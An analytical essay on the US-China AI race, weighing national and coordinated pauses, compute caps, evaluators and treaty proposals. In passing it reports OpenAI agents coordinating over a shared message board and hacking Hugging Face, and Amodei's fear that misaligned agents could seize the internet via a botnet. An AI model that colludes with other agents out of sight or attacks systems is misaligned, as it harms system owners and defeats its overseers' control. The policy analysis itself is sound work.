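Katzke and Futerman identify two conditions for a decisive military advantage. The leader's military capability must jump so quickly that rivals can't keep up or intervene, and the leader must be able to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent. They point out that the United States might win an all-out war with China but isn't willing to lose a major city to do so. A handful of surviving Chinese missiles could therefore deter a more advanced United States from attacking.

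Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would overcome this too. Better sensors could find submarines and mobile launchers, swarms of tiny drones could sabotage warheads before anyone noticed, and robot factories could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile. Rendall and colleagues report that the political scientist James Fearon expects countermeasures to defeat such methods. They also cite work suggesting that advanced AI might make nuclear weapons easier to protect in some respects.

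Nobody can settle with evidence whether a superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power, because the weapons involved don't exist. Daniel Deudney and Devanshu Singh, whom Rendall and colleagues discuss, attribute almost godlike powers to a superintelligence. On that view, people guessing at the answer are like gorillas trying to work out how humans might defeat them.

The comparison is a reason not to rule out a successful attack, but it also suggests that the leading country would have trouble knowing whether its attack would work. A disarming strike has to destroy almost everything at the first attempt, using methods that nobody has tried against that opponent. A president who was 95% confident of success would still be accepting a one-in-twenty chance of nuclear retaliation. So Fearon seems more likely to be right about the first years after a breakthrough, although the leading country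 could do great harm in other ways, such as by crippling a rival's computer networks.

Rendall and colleagues note that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could increase the danger of war by making governments quick to use their weapons in a crisis.

### The Manhattan Trap

The title of Katzke and Futerman's paper, "The Manhattan Trap", refers to the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the atomic bomb. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a similar programme for artificial general intelligence. For the sake of argument, Katzke and Futerman accept the premises of people who want such a programme, namely that superintelligence brings a decisive military advantage and that states are well informed, rational and mainly concerned with survival. They then ask what a rival with the same beliefs would do when it saw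 the United States approaching superintelligence.

The trailing country would presumably try to steal the leader's work. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that infiltrating American labs was "trivial" for China, and that someone could pass on the essential algorithms in a one-hour call. Imitation takes even less effort. Bessent told Congress in September that Chinese firms distil American closed models, as Revell (2026) reports in *Bessent says US needs more open-source AI models to compete with China*.

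Aschenbrenner's answer is to lock down the labs quickly. Katzke and Futerman doubt that this would be enough, since spies got key information out of even the Manhattan Project. Cutting computers off from outside networks and watching staff closely would also be expensive and might drive away the best researchers. Gathering everything in one secure place would make the project easier to destroy in a single attack.

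If the security did work, the rival would have few options except force. Katzke and Futerman describe a limited attack on data centres or chip factories, perhaps with cyberweapons or conventional missiles, by a government that hoped to avoid a full nuclear war. They cite a war game about advanced AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The leader therefore either loses most of its lead to spies or keeps it and risks an attack.

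They see three ways out and reject them all:

- The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it isn't racing and the United States has no need to race either.
- The United States might hide its progress, but a project this large would be visible in its use of electricity, chips and staff.
- The rival might think it could still win, but the race would then be so close that nobody could afford to slow down for safety.

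The reply to the first of these is weaker than it looks, because Aschenbrenner only expects China's leaders to "wake up" later, and a country might sensibly want to be well ahead by then. His plan still has a dangerous moment. Once an American victory looks certain, he would have the United States offer China a deal, partly to prevent a last-ditch attack. The United States would promise not to interfere in China's affairs and to share the peaceful benefits. But China would have to believe that promise when nothing could hold the United States to it.

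Rendall and colleagues aren't convinced that an attack is likely. They argue that governments may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until it arrives, that cyberattacks might not stop a large programme, and that it's hard to imagine a government going to war with a nuclear power over seemingly harmless research. They make an exception for when a rival's AI is visibly improving itself at great speed. The United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government might do so again to avoid permanent inferiority. They also think an AI race would make war more likely in a crisis over Taiwan, where many advanced chips are made.

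The risk of war therefore depends heavily on how visible the lead is. A six-month gap between products that anyone can buy has not provoked an attack so far. A secret programme that its supporters described as a route to military dominance would be more likely to provoke one.

Katzke and Futerman's second danger is loss of control. They take no position on how likely it is in general, but argue that the racers' own premises make it more likely, because a decisive advantage requires AI to improve extremely fast, which leaves the least time to learn how to control it. The same premises make losing control as harmful as possible, since a system that could beat every army could also beat its owner's. Supporters of a lead reply that the leader could slow down near the end. That works only if the lead is long and the leader is willing to give some of it up, and Rendall and colleagues find little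 sign that the Trump administration cares whether a superintelligence would pursue the goals its makers intended.

### A monopoly at home

The third danger is political and follows from the reasoning Aschenbrenner applies to dictators. Katzke and Futerman argue that if superintelligence lets one state dominate all the others, then whoever controls it inside the United States could dominate everyone else there. That might be a company, the head of a government project or part of the security establishment. Soldiers can refuse an illegal order, but an AI would do so only if its developers had given it principles that outranked its operator's instructions. Deciding on those principles takes time and public debate, which a secret race would rule out.

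Aschenbrenner acknowledges that it will be hard for anyone to resist using such power, and hopes Americans can rely on "the wisdom of the Framers", whose constitution divides power between branches of government. Trump's comments in September give that hope little support. He said the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president", according to Garekar.

Those who favour an American lead can answer that an American monopoly with imperfect checks is better than a Chinese monopoly with none. This is persuasive if one or the other is bound to happen, but much less so if China isn't trying to build a superintelligence, because the United States would then be taking these risks to outpace a competitor that doesn't exist.

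### Whether China is racing

An example from Katzke and Futerman shows how the decision to build superintelligence can depend on the estimated chance that China will build it. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control if they build superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build it if they don't. If they consider Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control, they will accept the 10% risk and build. If the chance that China builds it were 5%, the same leaders should hold back. The numbers are invented, and the comparison leaves out war and the domestic danger.

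China wants to catch up in AI, but the evidence doesn't show whether it is trying to reach superintelligence first. Goldstein writes that China is determined to erase the American advantage in compute, and the hundreds of thousands of smuggled chips described earlier support this claim. He also suspects that its interest in safeguards is largely an attempt to reduce the American lead. But a government that wanted AI for its factories, army and exports would also buy and smuggle chips.

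Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who studies the rhetoric of the AI race, concludes that the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence and lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues, who quote him, largely agree. They see nothing like the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and they find that China, at least in public, doesn't obviously talk or act as if it wanted to beat the United States to superintelligence. They also point out that much of the lobbying for a race comes from American technology companies, which stand to gain from it. Some people in those companies probably believe what they say, and their interest in a race doesn't make them wrong.

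The largest known Chinese data centres are far smaller than the biggest American one, and DeepSeek doesn't plan to use its large order of Huawei chips for training. Bessent himself reports a "paucity of orders" from China for Nvidia's H200, the most advanced chip China can legally buy, according to AsiaOne. He thinks China wants to develop its own chips instead and is probably many years behind. If China's government expected the next two or three years to decide who dominates the world, it probably wouldn't turn down good chips to help its domestic industry.

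This evidence has limits. Chinese companies also get chips better than the H200 by smuggling them or renting them abroad, which could explain some of the missing orders. A secret programme might leave few public signs, although Katzke and Futerman's point about electricity, chips and staff applies to China as much as to the United States. Intentions can also change, and Rendall and colleagues cite an October 2025 NBC report that people in China were starting to talk about superintelligence.

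Aschenbrenner predicted that China would mobilise once it saw huge revenues, enormous data centres and the early automation of software engineering. Most of that has now happened, so if he was right, a full-scale Chinese effort should be starting to show. The evidence so far fits a country building up a domestic industry over many years better than one making an all-out effort. That makes a Chinese race less likely than Bessent's warnings suggest, but this is a judgement about late 2026, and American policy could change China's course. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the belief that it is already racing spreads.

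## The case for a country limiting its own AI first

If China isn't making an all-out attempt to build superintelligence, the United States has some room to hold back, and it could start on its own. Its legislature could pass a law that existing courts and inspectors would enforce, while a treaty would require a rival to sign and some way to check that the rival complies. People who favour national action may still think a treaty is necessary, but they think waiting for one is worse than starting now.

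Opponents tend to argue against the most extreme version of this view, a unilateral pause. Scott Alexander's *Every Debate On Pausing AI* is a comic dialogue in which a supporter keeps proposing a pause agreed with China and an opponent replies each time that America can't pause alone. The supporter eventually objects that "Almost nobody wants a unilateral pause!" and offers evidence. The campaign group PauseAI asks mainly for an international pause under a treaty that China would also sign. Eliezer Yudkowsky, probably the best-known advocate of stopping, writes that the goal is not for one's own country to cease research and fall behind. David Krueger, who spoke at recent protests, wants company leaders to agree to a conditional pause, then the United States and China, then everyone else.

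Only a few people want a country to pause its own AI development first. Lifland thinks the United States should pause as soon as possible and negotiate afterwards, and Sanders's proposal would start as an American law. Milder forms of national action include a short delay, safety conditions on the riskiest work, and a legal power to halt development, which the government might never use.

### Spending a lead or leaving the race

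Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, distinguishes restraint that one actor can exercise alone from collective restraint, in which several actors slow down because of how they interact with each other or with an outside body such as a regulator. An actor can be a company or a country, so a domestic limit is both kinds at once. It restrains all the country's competing firms collectively, while the country itself slows down alone.

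Individual restraint comes in two forms. In "burning a lead", an actor that is ahead slows down and spends the time on safety, but speeds up again before anyone passes it. In "dropping out of the race", the actor slows or stops even though it will fall behind.

Carlsmith lists several reasons a country might drop out of the AI race even if others stay in. Its government might consider the risk of continuing too high, or refuse to be the one that destroys humanity even if someone else will. It might hope to reduce the pressure on others a little, or want to follow the policy it wishes everyone in its position would follow. It could also continue its safety research, with more chips and people available for it. The weakness is that whoever stays in the race still endangers everyone.

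Both forms avoid one of Carlsmith's worries about international restraint, that a body strong enough to hold back great powers could itself become dangerous. A country that restrains only itself doesn't need such a body.

Even without a rival, a pause would delay whatever good a safe superintelligence would do. Carlsmith roughly estimates how much a pause must reduce the risk from misaligned AI to justify that delay. About 0.75% of people die each year, and he puts the yearly risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at 0.1%. If safe superintelligence would end both risks, a year's delay is worth it when it reduces the risk from misaligned AI by between 0.1 and 1 percentage point, depending on how much weight future generations get. For a six-month pause, the range is 0.05 to 0.5 points. He thinks the first few years of delay would easily achieve this, though later decades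 might not. The estimate doesn't include the added harm of losing ground to a rival.

### What a lead of eight months can buy

Suppose a country is eight months ahead and stops for six. If its rival carries on at the same speed, the country is still two months ahead when it resumes. In general,

lead afterwards = lead before − (rival's speed × length of pause)

where a speed of 1 means that the rival makes one month of ordinary progress per month. The example is on the generous side, since most recent estimates of the American lead in models run from three to nine months.

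| What the rival does during the six months | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Carries on as before | 8 − 6 | 2 months behind |
| Speeds up by a third | 8 − 8 | Level |
| Speeds up by half | 8 − 9 | 1 month ahead |
| Steals enough on the first day to cut the gap to two months, then carries on | 2 − 6 | 4 months ahead |
| Slows by half because it has less to copy | 8 − 3 | 5 months behind |

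A fairly small increase in the rival's speed uses up the whole lead. China would struggle to speed up while it is short of chips, but if its government saw a chance to overtake, it might give one company most of the chips the country has. Theft does more damage because it removes months of lead at once. A country that plans to use its lead by stopping development therefore needs secure laboratories first.

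The last row shows that a rival's dependence on copying can also help the leader, because a follower that wants to overtake has to do original work with far less compute. Carlsmith cites an estimate that better algorithms halve the compute needed for a given performance about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. At that rate, an actor with a tenth of the leader's compute could catch up in a little over two years if the leader stood still. With a ninth of the compute, Parrack's estimate for China, it would take about 25 months.

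The eight-month figure assumes that the follower gets no new chips and that algorithms keep improving at their usual rate. The follower would catch up sooner if it had more chips or automated its research, and later if it had less to copy or fewer chips for experiments. A well-guarded leader might therefore be able to wait longer than eight months, but American labs are not well guarded now.

A country could also use export restrictions to lengthen its lead before limiting its own AI. Anthropic, which would benefit commercially from such measures, thinks the United States and its allies could secure a lead of 12 to 24 months if they stopped the evasion of export controls and the distillation of American models. A country with a 12-month lead would still be six months ahead after a six-month pause.

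### Why the companies can't do it alone

In September 2026 the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, along with Elon Musk, publicly agreed that AI was moving too fast. *Everyone in AI wants to be stopped, so why is nobody stopping* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) reports the White House science adviser's answer that labs which believed their products were dangerous were free to stop, but none of them did.

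AI companies that call for a slowdown but keep building may be hypocrites, but sincere companies would have done the same. A company that stops alone loses customers and perhaps its best researchers, and a competitor releases much the same model a few months later. Every company could prefer that all of them slow down and still have good reason not to go first. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make the risks worse, but doubts that the industry should police itself. He points out that Anthropic is winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares.

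House Speaker Mike Johnson disagrees. He said in September that AI companies can regulate themselves and that a moratorium would make the United States lose its advantage over China, as Qi (2026) reports in *US AI ‘slow down vs no moratorium’ is not real conflict*, an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times.

Self-regulation would need an agreement among competitors. According to *What Would Need to Happen to Slow AI Development?* (Leicht and Singer, 2026), the companies would first have to define a slower pace, for example as a limit on what models can do or on how much compute goes into new ones. They would also need a way to check on each other, such as outside evaluators with access to internal models and records. Even then, the risk would be almost as high as before if one major developer stayed out, and some people think the president could use antitrust law against the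 companies that joined. Leicht concludes that the government would have to remove the legal obstacles and write the agreement into law so that nobody could defect. He also notes that Trump has shown no interest in this and that Congress seems unlikely to act in time.

A law that binds every domestic developer at once removes most of the competitive disadvantage of caution, because no American company loses business to another by obeying. Carlsmith considers this one of the basic functions of a state. He describes a system in which a company must submit a safety case (a structured argument, with evidence, that its next step is safe) to a neutral body and wait for approval. Companies could still compete and keep their trade secrets from one another. The regulator wouldn't need to build or control any AI, just as the US Federal Aviation Administration certifies aircraft without making them.

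A country can review safety cases much more easily alone than with a rival. If Chinese officials sat on an international review panel, the American government would probably assume that every secret in the safety cases would reach Beijing. A national regulator avoids this problem, so it can permit development to continue as well as order a halt. A country can also police research more credibly at home than abroad. Work on algorithms is hard to detect, but Carlsmith expects a serious domestic ban to deter most people even from that, because governments already forbid some research on chemical and biological weapons. He is only "comparatively optimistic" about domestic regulation, though, and still fairly pessimistic in absolute terms.

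A US law solves the problem between American firms, but it doesn't restrain a company in Shenzhen, so the problem between countries remains.

### Safety research helps rivals too

A country that learns how to control a superintelligence during a pause can share that knowledge with other countries. Rendall and colleagues argue that it would have good reason to do so, because no state has an interest in seeing a rival lose control of one. They cite the Cold War, when the United States shared information with the Soviet Union about permissive action links, devices that make it harder to use a nuclear weapon without authorisation. The United States was safer when Soviet weapons were harder to misuse.

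When many actors build a dangerous technology, the least careful one may determine the outcome. Rendall and colleagues think safety research can work the other way, because a solution that one state finds and shares is likely to spread. If so, the months a country spends on safety aren't entirely lost if its rival overtakes it, because the rival could use the results.

The comparison with permissive action links is slightly too favourable. Such a lock doesn't make a warhead more destructive, whereas a method that makes an AI system follow instructions more reliably may also make it more useful to an army. Carlsmith notes that sharing safety work can reveal valuable secrets, although he thinks that problem is manageable. Rendall and colleagues themselves say that AI is quicker and easier to build without regard for safety, so a rival would probably be more willing to adopt a safety method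 that adds little time or effort than one that slows development.

### Whether safety rules lose the race

Johnson's warning about China is an example of what Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, calls the "Regulation Sacrifice", the belief that a country should put off safety rules until it has won. Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, accepts national security as the goal and asks whether deregulation would serve it. He argues that three assumptions must all be true:

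- A burst of unregulated speed produces a lead that lasts.
- Safety rules slow developers enough to matter.
- Getting there first adds more security than hasty deployment takes away.

Abiri cites a public leaderboard where people compare answers from different models. The best American model's lead over the best Chinese one fell from 9.3% in January 2024 to 1.7% in February 2025. Between November 2022 and October 2024, the cost of running a model fell from $20 to $0.07 per million tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Because researchers change jobs and developers publish models, many companies can do next year what one company can do this year.

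This evidence is old, and some of it is weaker than it looks. On one of Abiri's benchmarks the gap shrank to 0.3 percentage points, but gaps on a test shrink as everyone approaches full marks. The United States is still ahead almost two years later, and some observers think its lead is growing. Each capability spreads within months, but the leader keeps producing new ones. Abiri is still right that a shifting lead of a few months isn't a secure victory after which a government could safely start to regulate.

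For the second assumption, he relies largely on experience with environmental law, where reviews of the evidence find that regulation usually has small effects on competitiveness and can encourage cleaner inventions. He adds that clear rules can help companies, because uncertainty about who is liable for harm also causes delay. Cars are an imperfect guide to an industry where leads are measured in months. China is perhaps a better guide, because its developers have had to file their algorithms with the government and undergo security assessments since 2023, and they are still less than a year behind.

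Abiri argues that a country without safeguards exposes itself to cyberattacks and propaganda first, then to engineered pathogens, and eventually to systems that nobody controls. A lead of a few months gives little protection if rivals soon have the same capabilities.

Abiri describes how each country's deregulation becomes the next country's excuse. China's 2023 draft rules for generative AI would have required a licence for every service. The final version dropped this requirement, and scholars Abiri cites suspect that fear of falling behind was one reason. A country that kept its own rules would at least not give its rival that excuse.

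Abiri makes a good case for testing, disclosure and perhaps licensing, but not for a pause. His claim that safety rules cause little delay can't apply to a pause, because its whole purpose is to delay development.

### How one country's rules spread

A domestic limit might also change what companies do abroad. The legal scholar Anu Bradford named this the "Brussels effect", because the European Union often sets standards that the rest of the world ends up following. Companies apply a strict rule everywhere if the market that imposes it is too valuable to leave and making a separate version of the product for that market is expensive. Other governments may also copy the law, sometimes because their own exporters already comply with it.

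AI seems well suited to the first mechanism in one respect. A developer trains a frontier model once, at enormous cost, and then sells it in many countries, so it makes little sense to train a safer version only for Europe. In 2025, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which includes duties to assess and reduce severe risks. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had suggested in 2023 that the company might leave Europe if it couldn't comply with the rules, but withdrew the threat within days. As for the second mechanism, South Korea has passed a broad AI law that resembles the European one in some respects.

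But companies can easily divide the market once a model exists. Meta's licence for some of its 2024 models excluded people and firms based in the EU, and Meta refused to sign the code. Other governments have also been inconsistent in copying the EU's rules. Senator Ted Cruz warned that "European-style regulations" were the way to lose to China, and Abiri cites accounts of the US pressing allies to regulate less. The EU itself now puts more emphasis on competitiveness in its plans.

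The American market is larger and most frontier developers are based there, so an "American effect" might be stronger. It would still work best for rules about products. A Chinese company that wants American customers might run American safety tests, but a company that publishes its weights for free, or a ministry that wants a model for its own use, would lose much less by ignoring them. A pause is even harder to export this way, because a developer that trains a powerful model and keeps it in-house isn't selling anything a foreign regulator can block.

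### Stopping too early

In 2023 Amodei told Congress that pausing American AI would only "hand over its power" to adversaries (quoted in Abiri). By September 2026 he wanted developers to slow down. Many people who take AI's dangers seriously still hold a version of his earlier view, and they object mainly to the timing.

Suppose the United States has an eight-month lead and uses six months of it to pause now, on models that turn out to be manageable. When a later model shows signs of real danger, the United States can pause for at most two months without letting China overtake it. The six months would probably have been more useful then, because researchers could have studied the dangerous system itself and had better AI to help them. A closer race also leaves both sides less time for safety. Similarly, someone who wants fewer nuclear weapons can welcome a small cut as a gesture but oppose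 scrapping a whole arsenal before the other side has agreed to anything.

One reply is that the lead may not last anyway. A spy could steal most of it next year, leaving the country with neither the lead nor the safety research it could have done by slowing down. Another is that the rival might slow down too, because it would have less to copy or less reason to hurry. A rival won't necessarily race whatever happens, but there is little sign so far that China would slow down. Its foreign ministry dismissed Amodei's appeal as "fearmongering", according to Leicht and Singer, and Chinese experts quoted by Qi saw the American debate over slowing down as a disagreement about how best to contain China. Singer thinks Beijing may change its mind if Chinese companies find similar dangers in their own models. Tighter chip controls would lengthen the lead and so allow a longer pause, but they would also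 make the pause look less like goodwill, which would make Beijing harder to persuade.

A stronger reply, from Parrack, is that America's real advantage is its compute rather than a few months of research. A pause in model development doesn't remove any chips, and they will matter more as AI takes over research. He therefore thinks the United States has room to slow down, though he considers what would happen if China pooled its compute, export controls failed or the United States lost its lead by accident. Losing it by accident would do more harm once AI does the research, because each month of lead could then represent several months of progress at the old rate.

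The objection is persuasive against a long, early pause that continues whatever the rival does, but much weaker against what Carlsmith calls "building the brakes", or preparing to stop before deciding whether to. A government could set up a regulator, require safety cases and secure the labs now, using perhaps a few weeks of its lead and saving the rest for later. It would still have to recognise when to stop, and the officials responsible would by then have spent years hearing that every month counts. That is a reason to write at least some of the conditions for a halt into law in advance.

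## The case for shared safety standards and a common pace

A national law can stop American companies from undercutting one another, but developers elsewhere can carry on. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) roughly estimate how long others would take to catch up. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian organisation that wants governments to stop the development of superintelligence. If the United States paused alone, they think the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. If the US and China paused together but nobody enforced the pause elsewhere, the next developer would need perhaps a couple of years. Both figures may be too low, since the followers would have nobody left to copy. By these estimates, adding one country makes the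 pause about four times as long, which is the simplest argument for acting together.

Anthropic made the same point about companies in June, when it suggested a worldwide slowdown, as Pigman (2026) reports in *Anthropic calls for pause of global AI development*. It said a pause by one company alone "would change who the front-runner is", a phrase Stephen Downes repeats in a comment on Amodei's September essay.

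The headline of Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) uses the usual model of this problem. Suppose two labs each score the outcome at 3 points if both slow down, 1 if both race, and 0 if they slow down while the other races. If racing while the other slows down is worth 4, each lab does better by racing whatever the other does, so both race and end up with 1. To get out of this prisoner's dilemma, the labs need an enforceable rule. But a lab whose leaders think racing could kill everyone, themselves included, might score racing while the other slows down at only 2. If both labs score it this way, each would gladly slow down if it trusted the other to do so, and a promise that both can check might be enough.

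In July, protesters in San Francisco demanded that the head of every major lab publicly promise to pause if every other major lab in the world credibly did the same (Sloan, 2026, *Report from the march to Stop the AI Race*).

A common safety standard also gives developers less reason to relocate. A developer that faces a strict safety test in California and none in Malaysia has some reason to train its next model in Malaysia. If both places require the same test, moving doesn't avoid it, and neither government has to fear losing data centres to the other by being cautious. The standard has to cover every country with enough chips for frontier training, but there are currently few such countries.

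People who accept all this still want very different things.

| Proposal | Who must comply | With what | Who enforces it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reporting and exchange of test methods | Developers and their governments | Telling others about dangerous failures and sharing ways to test for them | National authorities |
| Common tests and thresholds | Developers of frontier models | Passing agreed tests, or taking agreed precautions, before going further | National regulators, with outside evaluators |
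| A common pace | All leading developers | An agreed limit on the rate of progress | Governments, with evaluators inside the companies |
| An inspection agency or non-proliferation treaty | States | Opening data centres to inspectors, and perhaps not building frontier AI at all | An international agency |
| A cap on training or new data centres | States, and through them anyone with many chips | A fixed limit on compute | National authorities, with other states checking |
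| A halt | Everyone | No work towards superintelligence | A coalition under US and Chinese leadership |

### Reporting failures and agreeing on tests

The mildest proposals don't require anyone to slow down. A developer whose model did something dangerous would tell its government, which would warn other governments. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that OpenAI trained models for months while they had access to what was in effect a shared message board, and found out only after its agents had hacked Hugging Face. Amodei says that similar but less severe incidents have happened across the industry, including at Anthropic. If companies had been required to report those incidents, someone might have looked for the message board sooner. But a report can reveal trade secrets or a weakness that others could exploit, and governments would probably keep quiet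 about failures in their military programmes.

Common tests are more demanding, but the companies now accept them in principle. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) reports that Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, says everyone at the frontier agrees that third parties should test AI systems and use the results to develop standards. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei proposed that developers publish their test results and regular risk reports, and hire at least one qualified independent evaluator. California and New York already require some of this. David Sacks, formerly Trump's AI czar, complains that Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", referring to the offices that issue American driving licences. The reply in Fortune is that many industries thrive despite safety regulation.

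A test slows a developer only if failing it has consequences. *Coordinated Pausing*, written when tests for dangerous capabilities were new, proposes that a developer whose model fails such a test pause some of its work and tell the other developers, who would pause related work too. They would study the danger, put safeguards in place and resume once they reached an agreed safety threshold. Without the shared pause, the company that tested most carefully would lose the most time. In a survey of 51 experts cited in the paper, 93% thought labs should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities.

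This arrangement is attractive as long as the tests work. Developers of safe models lose little time, and the others stop because their models are unsafe. But Scher and colleagues argue that nobody has reliable methods for predicting when an AI system will become dangerous. If they are right, a limit on time or compute is safer because it doesn't depend on anyone recognising a dangerous model, although it also slows harmless work. Much of the disagreement about stricter proposals comes from differences in how far people trust the tests.

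### The "Pacing the Frontier" petition

On 28 July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the "technical and governance tools" for deliberately pacing automated AI development. They argue that the leading companies may be close to automating AI research, which could make capabilities grow faster than anyone can understand or control. Every company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the tools for coordinating a slowdown don't exist yet.

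The signatories asked for a way to slow or stop the automation of AI research, which is narrower than AI development in general. They could sign without agreeing that it was time to use it.

A copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) made in *Pacing the Frontier* on the first day has 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. By 2 August the total was 1,324, according to Willison (2026). The names include Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, and both OpenAI and Anthropic endorsed the statement as companies. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, reproduces a rough count by employer:

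| Company | Signatories | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google, including DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The staff numbers come from LinkedIn, so the percentages are approximate. About 96% of employees at these companies hadn't signed the statement when somebody counted, at most a day after publication, though many may not have seen it. Mowshowitz thinks the organisers concentrated on senior people. SpaceX, which now owns Elon Musk's AI company xAI, was conspicuously absent.

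The Decoder points out that the signatories agree on little beyond the request. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, doesn't know whether a slowdown will ever be necessary but thinks it would be negligent to have no plan for one. He would start with the United States and China, without waiting for the rest of the world. His colleague Leo Gao believes the world is already in a "deadly race" and must coordinate to survive.

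Nate Soares of MIRI called the statement "decent by the standards of 2024" and accused its drafters of playing down the risk. He argued that if engineers disagreed about whether a bridge had a small or a very large chance of collapsing, somebody would close it, and nobody would begin the announcement by praising the better commutes it might bring. He also doubts that "security measures" and "oversight", two of the things the signatories want time for, would help once AI was rapidly improving itself. Mowshowitz shares some of these complaints but defends the vagueness, arguing that stronger wording would have attracted fewer signatures. That seems right for a first step. But while the statement is good evidence of what people inside the labs fear, it is poor evidence of what limits they would tolerate, since no signatory has accepted a particular one.

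### Amodei's call for a slowdown

Six weeks later Amodei went further and asked for a slower pace now. He said that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because it was helping to build its successors, and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a large group of misaligned agents might do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over the internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

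Amodei thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers. He compares it to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models are worth studying, so he now believes that an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels could greatly reduce the risk. His plan has three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

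1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have. They check that it follows its safety practices, report incidents and help to assess how it trains its models. Banks sometimes have government supervisors working inside them in a similar way.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. Some of this is legally difficult, so they need help from their governments.
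3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the evaluators at once and has since started working with them. The same day, Sam Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and promised that OpenAI would give evaluators similar access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development* (Murphy, 2026) describes the three men as calling for a global slowdown. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, agreed too, according to *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (Trent, 2026). But the only definite commitment in Altman's reply is to give evaluators access, which doesn't itself slow development. Evaluators can check whether a company has slowed down, but this is useful only once there is a limit to check against.

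In November, Amodei outlined a law with five elements. Developers would have to assess risks, submit to testing and audits, and allow embedded evaluators. The law would also set a speed limit to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and broader rules on pace. He still considers a pause infeasible and undesirable, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

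The step that involves China is the least developed. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". Beijing would have to accept a common pace with a country that is trying to keep it short of chips, and so agree to stay second. Washington could relax the controls in exchange for a deal, but it would then lose part of the lead Amodei wants to preserve. Three state legislators who wrote American AI safety laws put more hope in cooperation. In a letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026), they write that coordinated pacing is probably the only thing that could prevent a catastrophe, though they address the labs and not foreign governments.

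### Inspectors and a non-proliferation treaty

A company's management can abandon a promise whenever it wants, but a treaty binds the state, which remains responsible if a company abandons its promise.

Most proposals of this sort borrow from nuclear arms control. Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that they aren't diverting nuclear material. In return they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to work towards disarmament. An AI treaty could offer countries without frontier developers a similar exchange.

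Copying the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty directly would work badly for AI. Its strictest rules apply to states without nuclear weapons, and an AI treaty that mainly restricted countries without frontier developers would leave most of the danger in place. Inspections inside the United States and China would be far more valuable, but both governments would find them far harder to accept. The International Atomic Energy Agency also can't punish violations. It refers them to the United Nations Security Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

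The Toda Peace Institute, responding to Amodei's idea of a coalition of democracies, argues that the rest of the world is unlikely to cooperate with a system that advanced economies have designed and then presented to it. Democracies would also weaken their own claim to make rules if they excluded others from the process.

### Caps on compute, and Plan A

The next step up is to limit the inputs to AI development before seeing what they produce. A freeze on new data centres would be the easiest cap to observe, because large building sites are hard to hide for long, but it would only partly slow progress. Sales of AI computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. Together, these increase effective computing power 7.5-fold a year. If the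 number of chips stopped increasing but algorithms kept improving at the same rate, that growth would fall to threefold, and progress would continue at a little over half its former speed (log 3 divided by log 7.5). It might slow further, since researchers need chips to test new algorithms.

A cap on training compute applies to each training run. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) is an early draft of such a cap and draws some of its principles from the nuclear treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention.

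The most elaborate recent proposal of this kind is *AI 2040*, or "Plan A", which the AI Futures Project published on 9 July 2026. The same group had published *AI 2027*, a forecast of how an American race with China might spin out of control. Plan A is also a story told year by year, but the group offers it as a recommendation, "the least bad plan we currently know of". In the story, the American and Chinese governments intervene, which delays the arrival of superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

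Axios' *First look* (2026) explains that the plan proposes a delay instead of a permanent ban, on the view that people can't prevent superintelligence for good but can slow it down until the world is ready. Buteau reads the plan as an argument that governing AI requires a treaty on compute because voluntary promises by labs won't be enough. Governments would also have to restrict dangerous research on algorithms, for the reason the arithmetic above suggests. AI companies' shares would presumably crash, and governments might have to compensate them.

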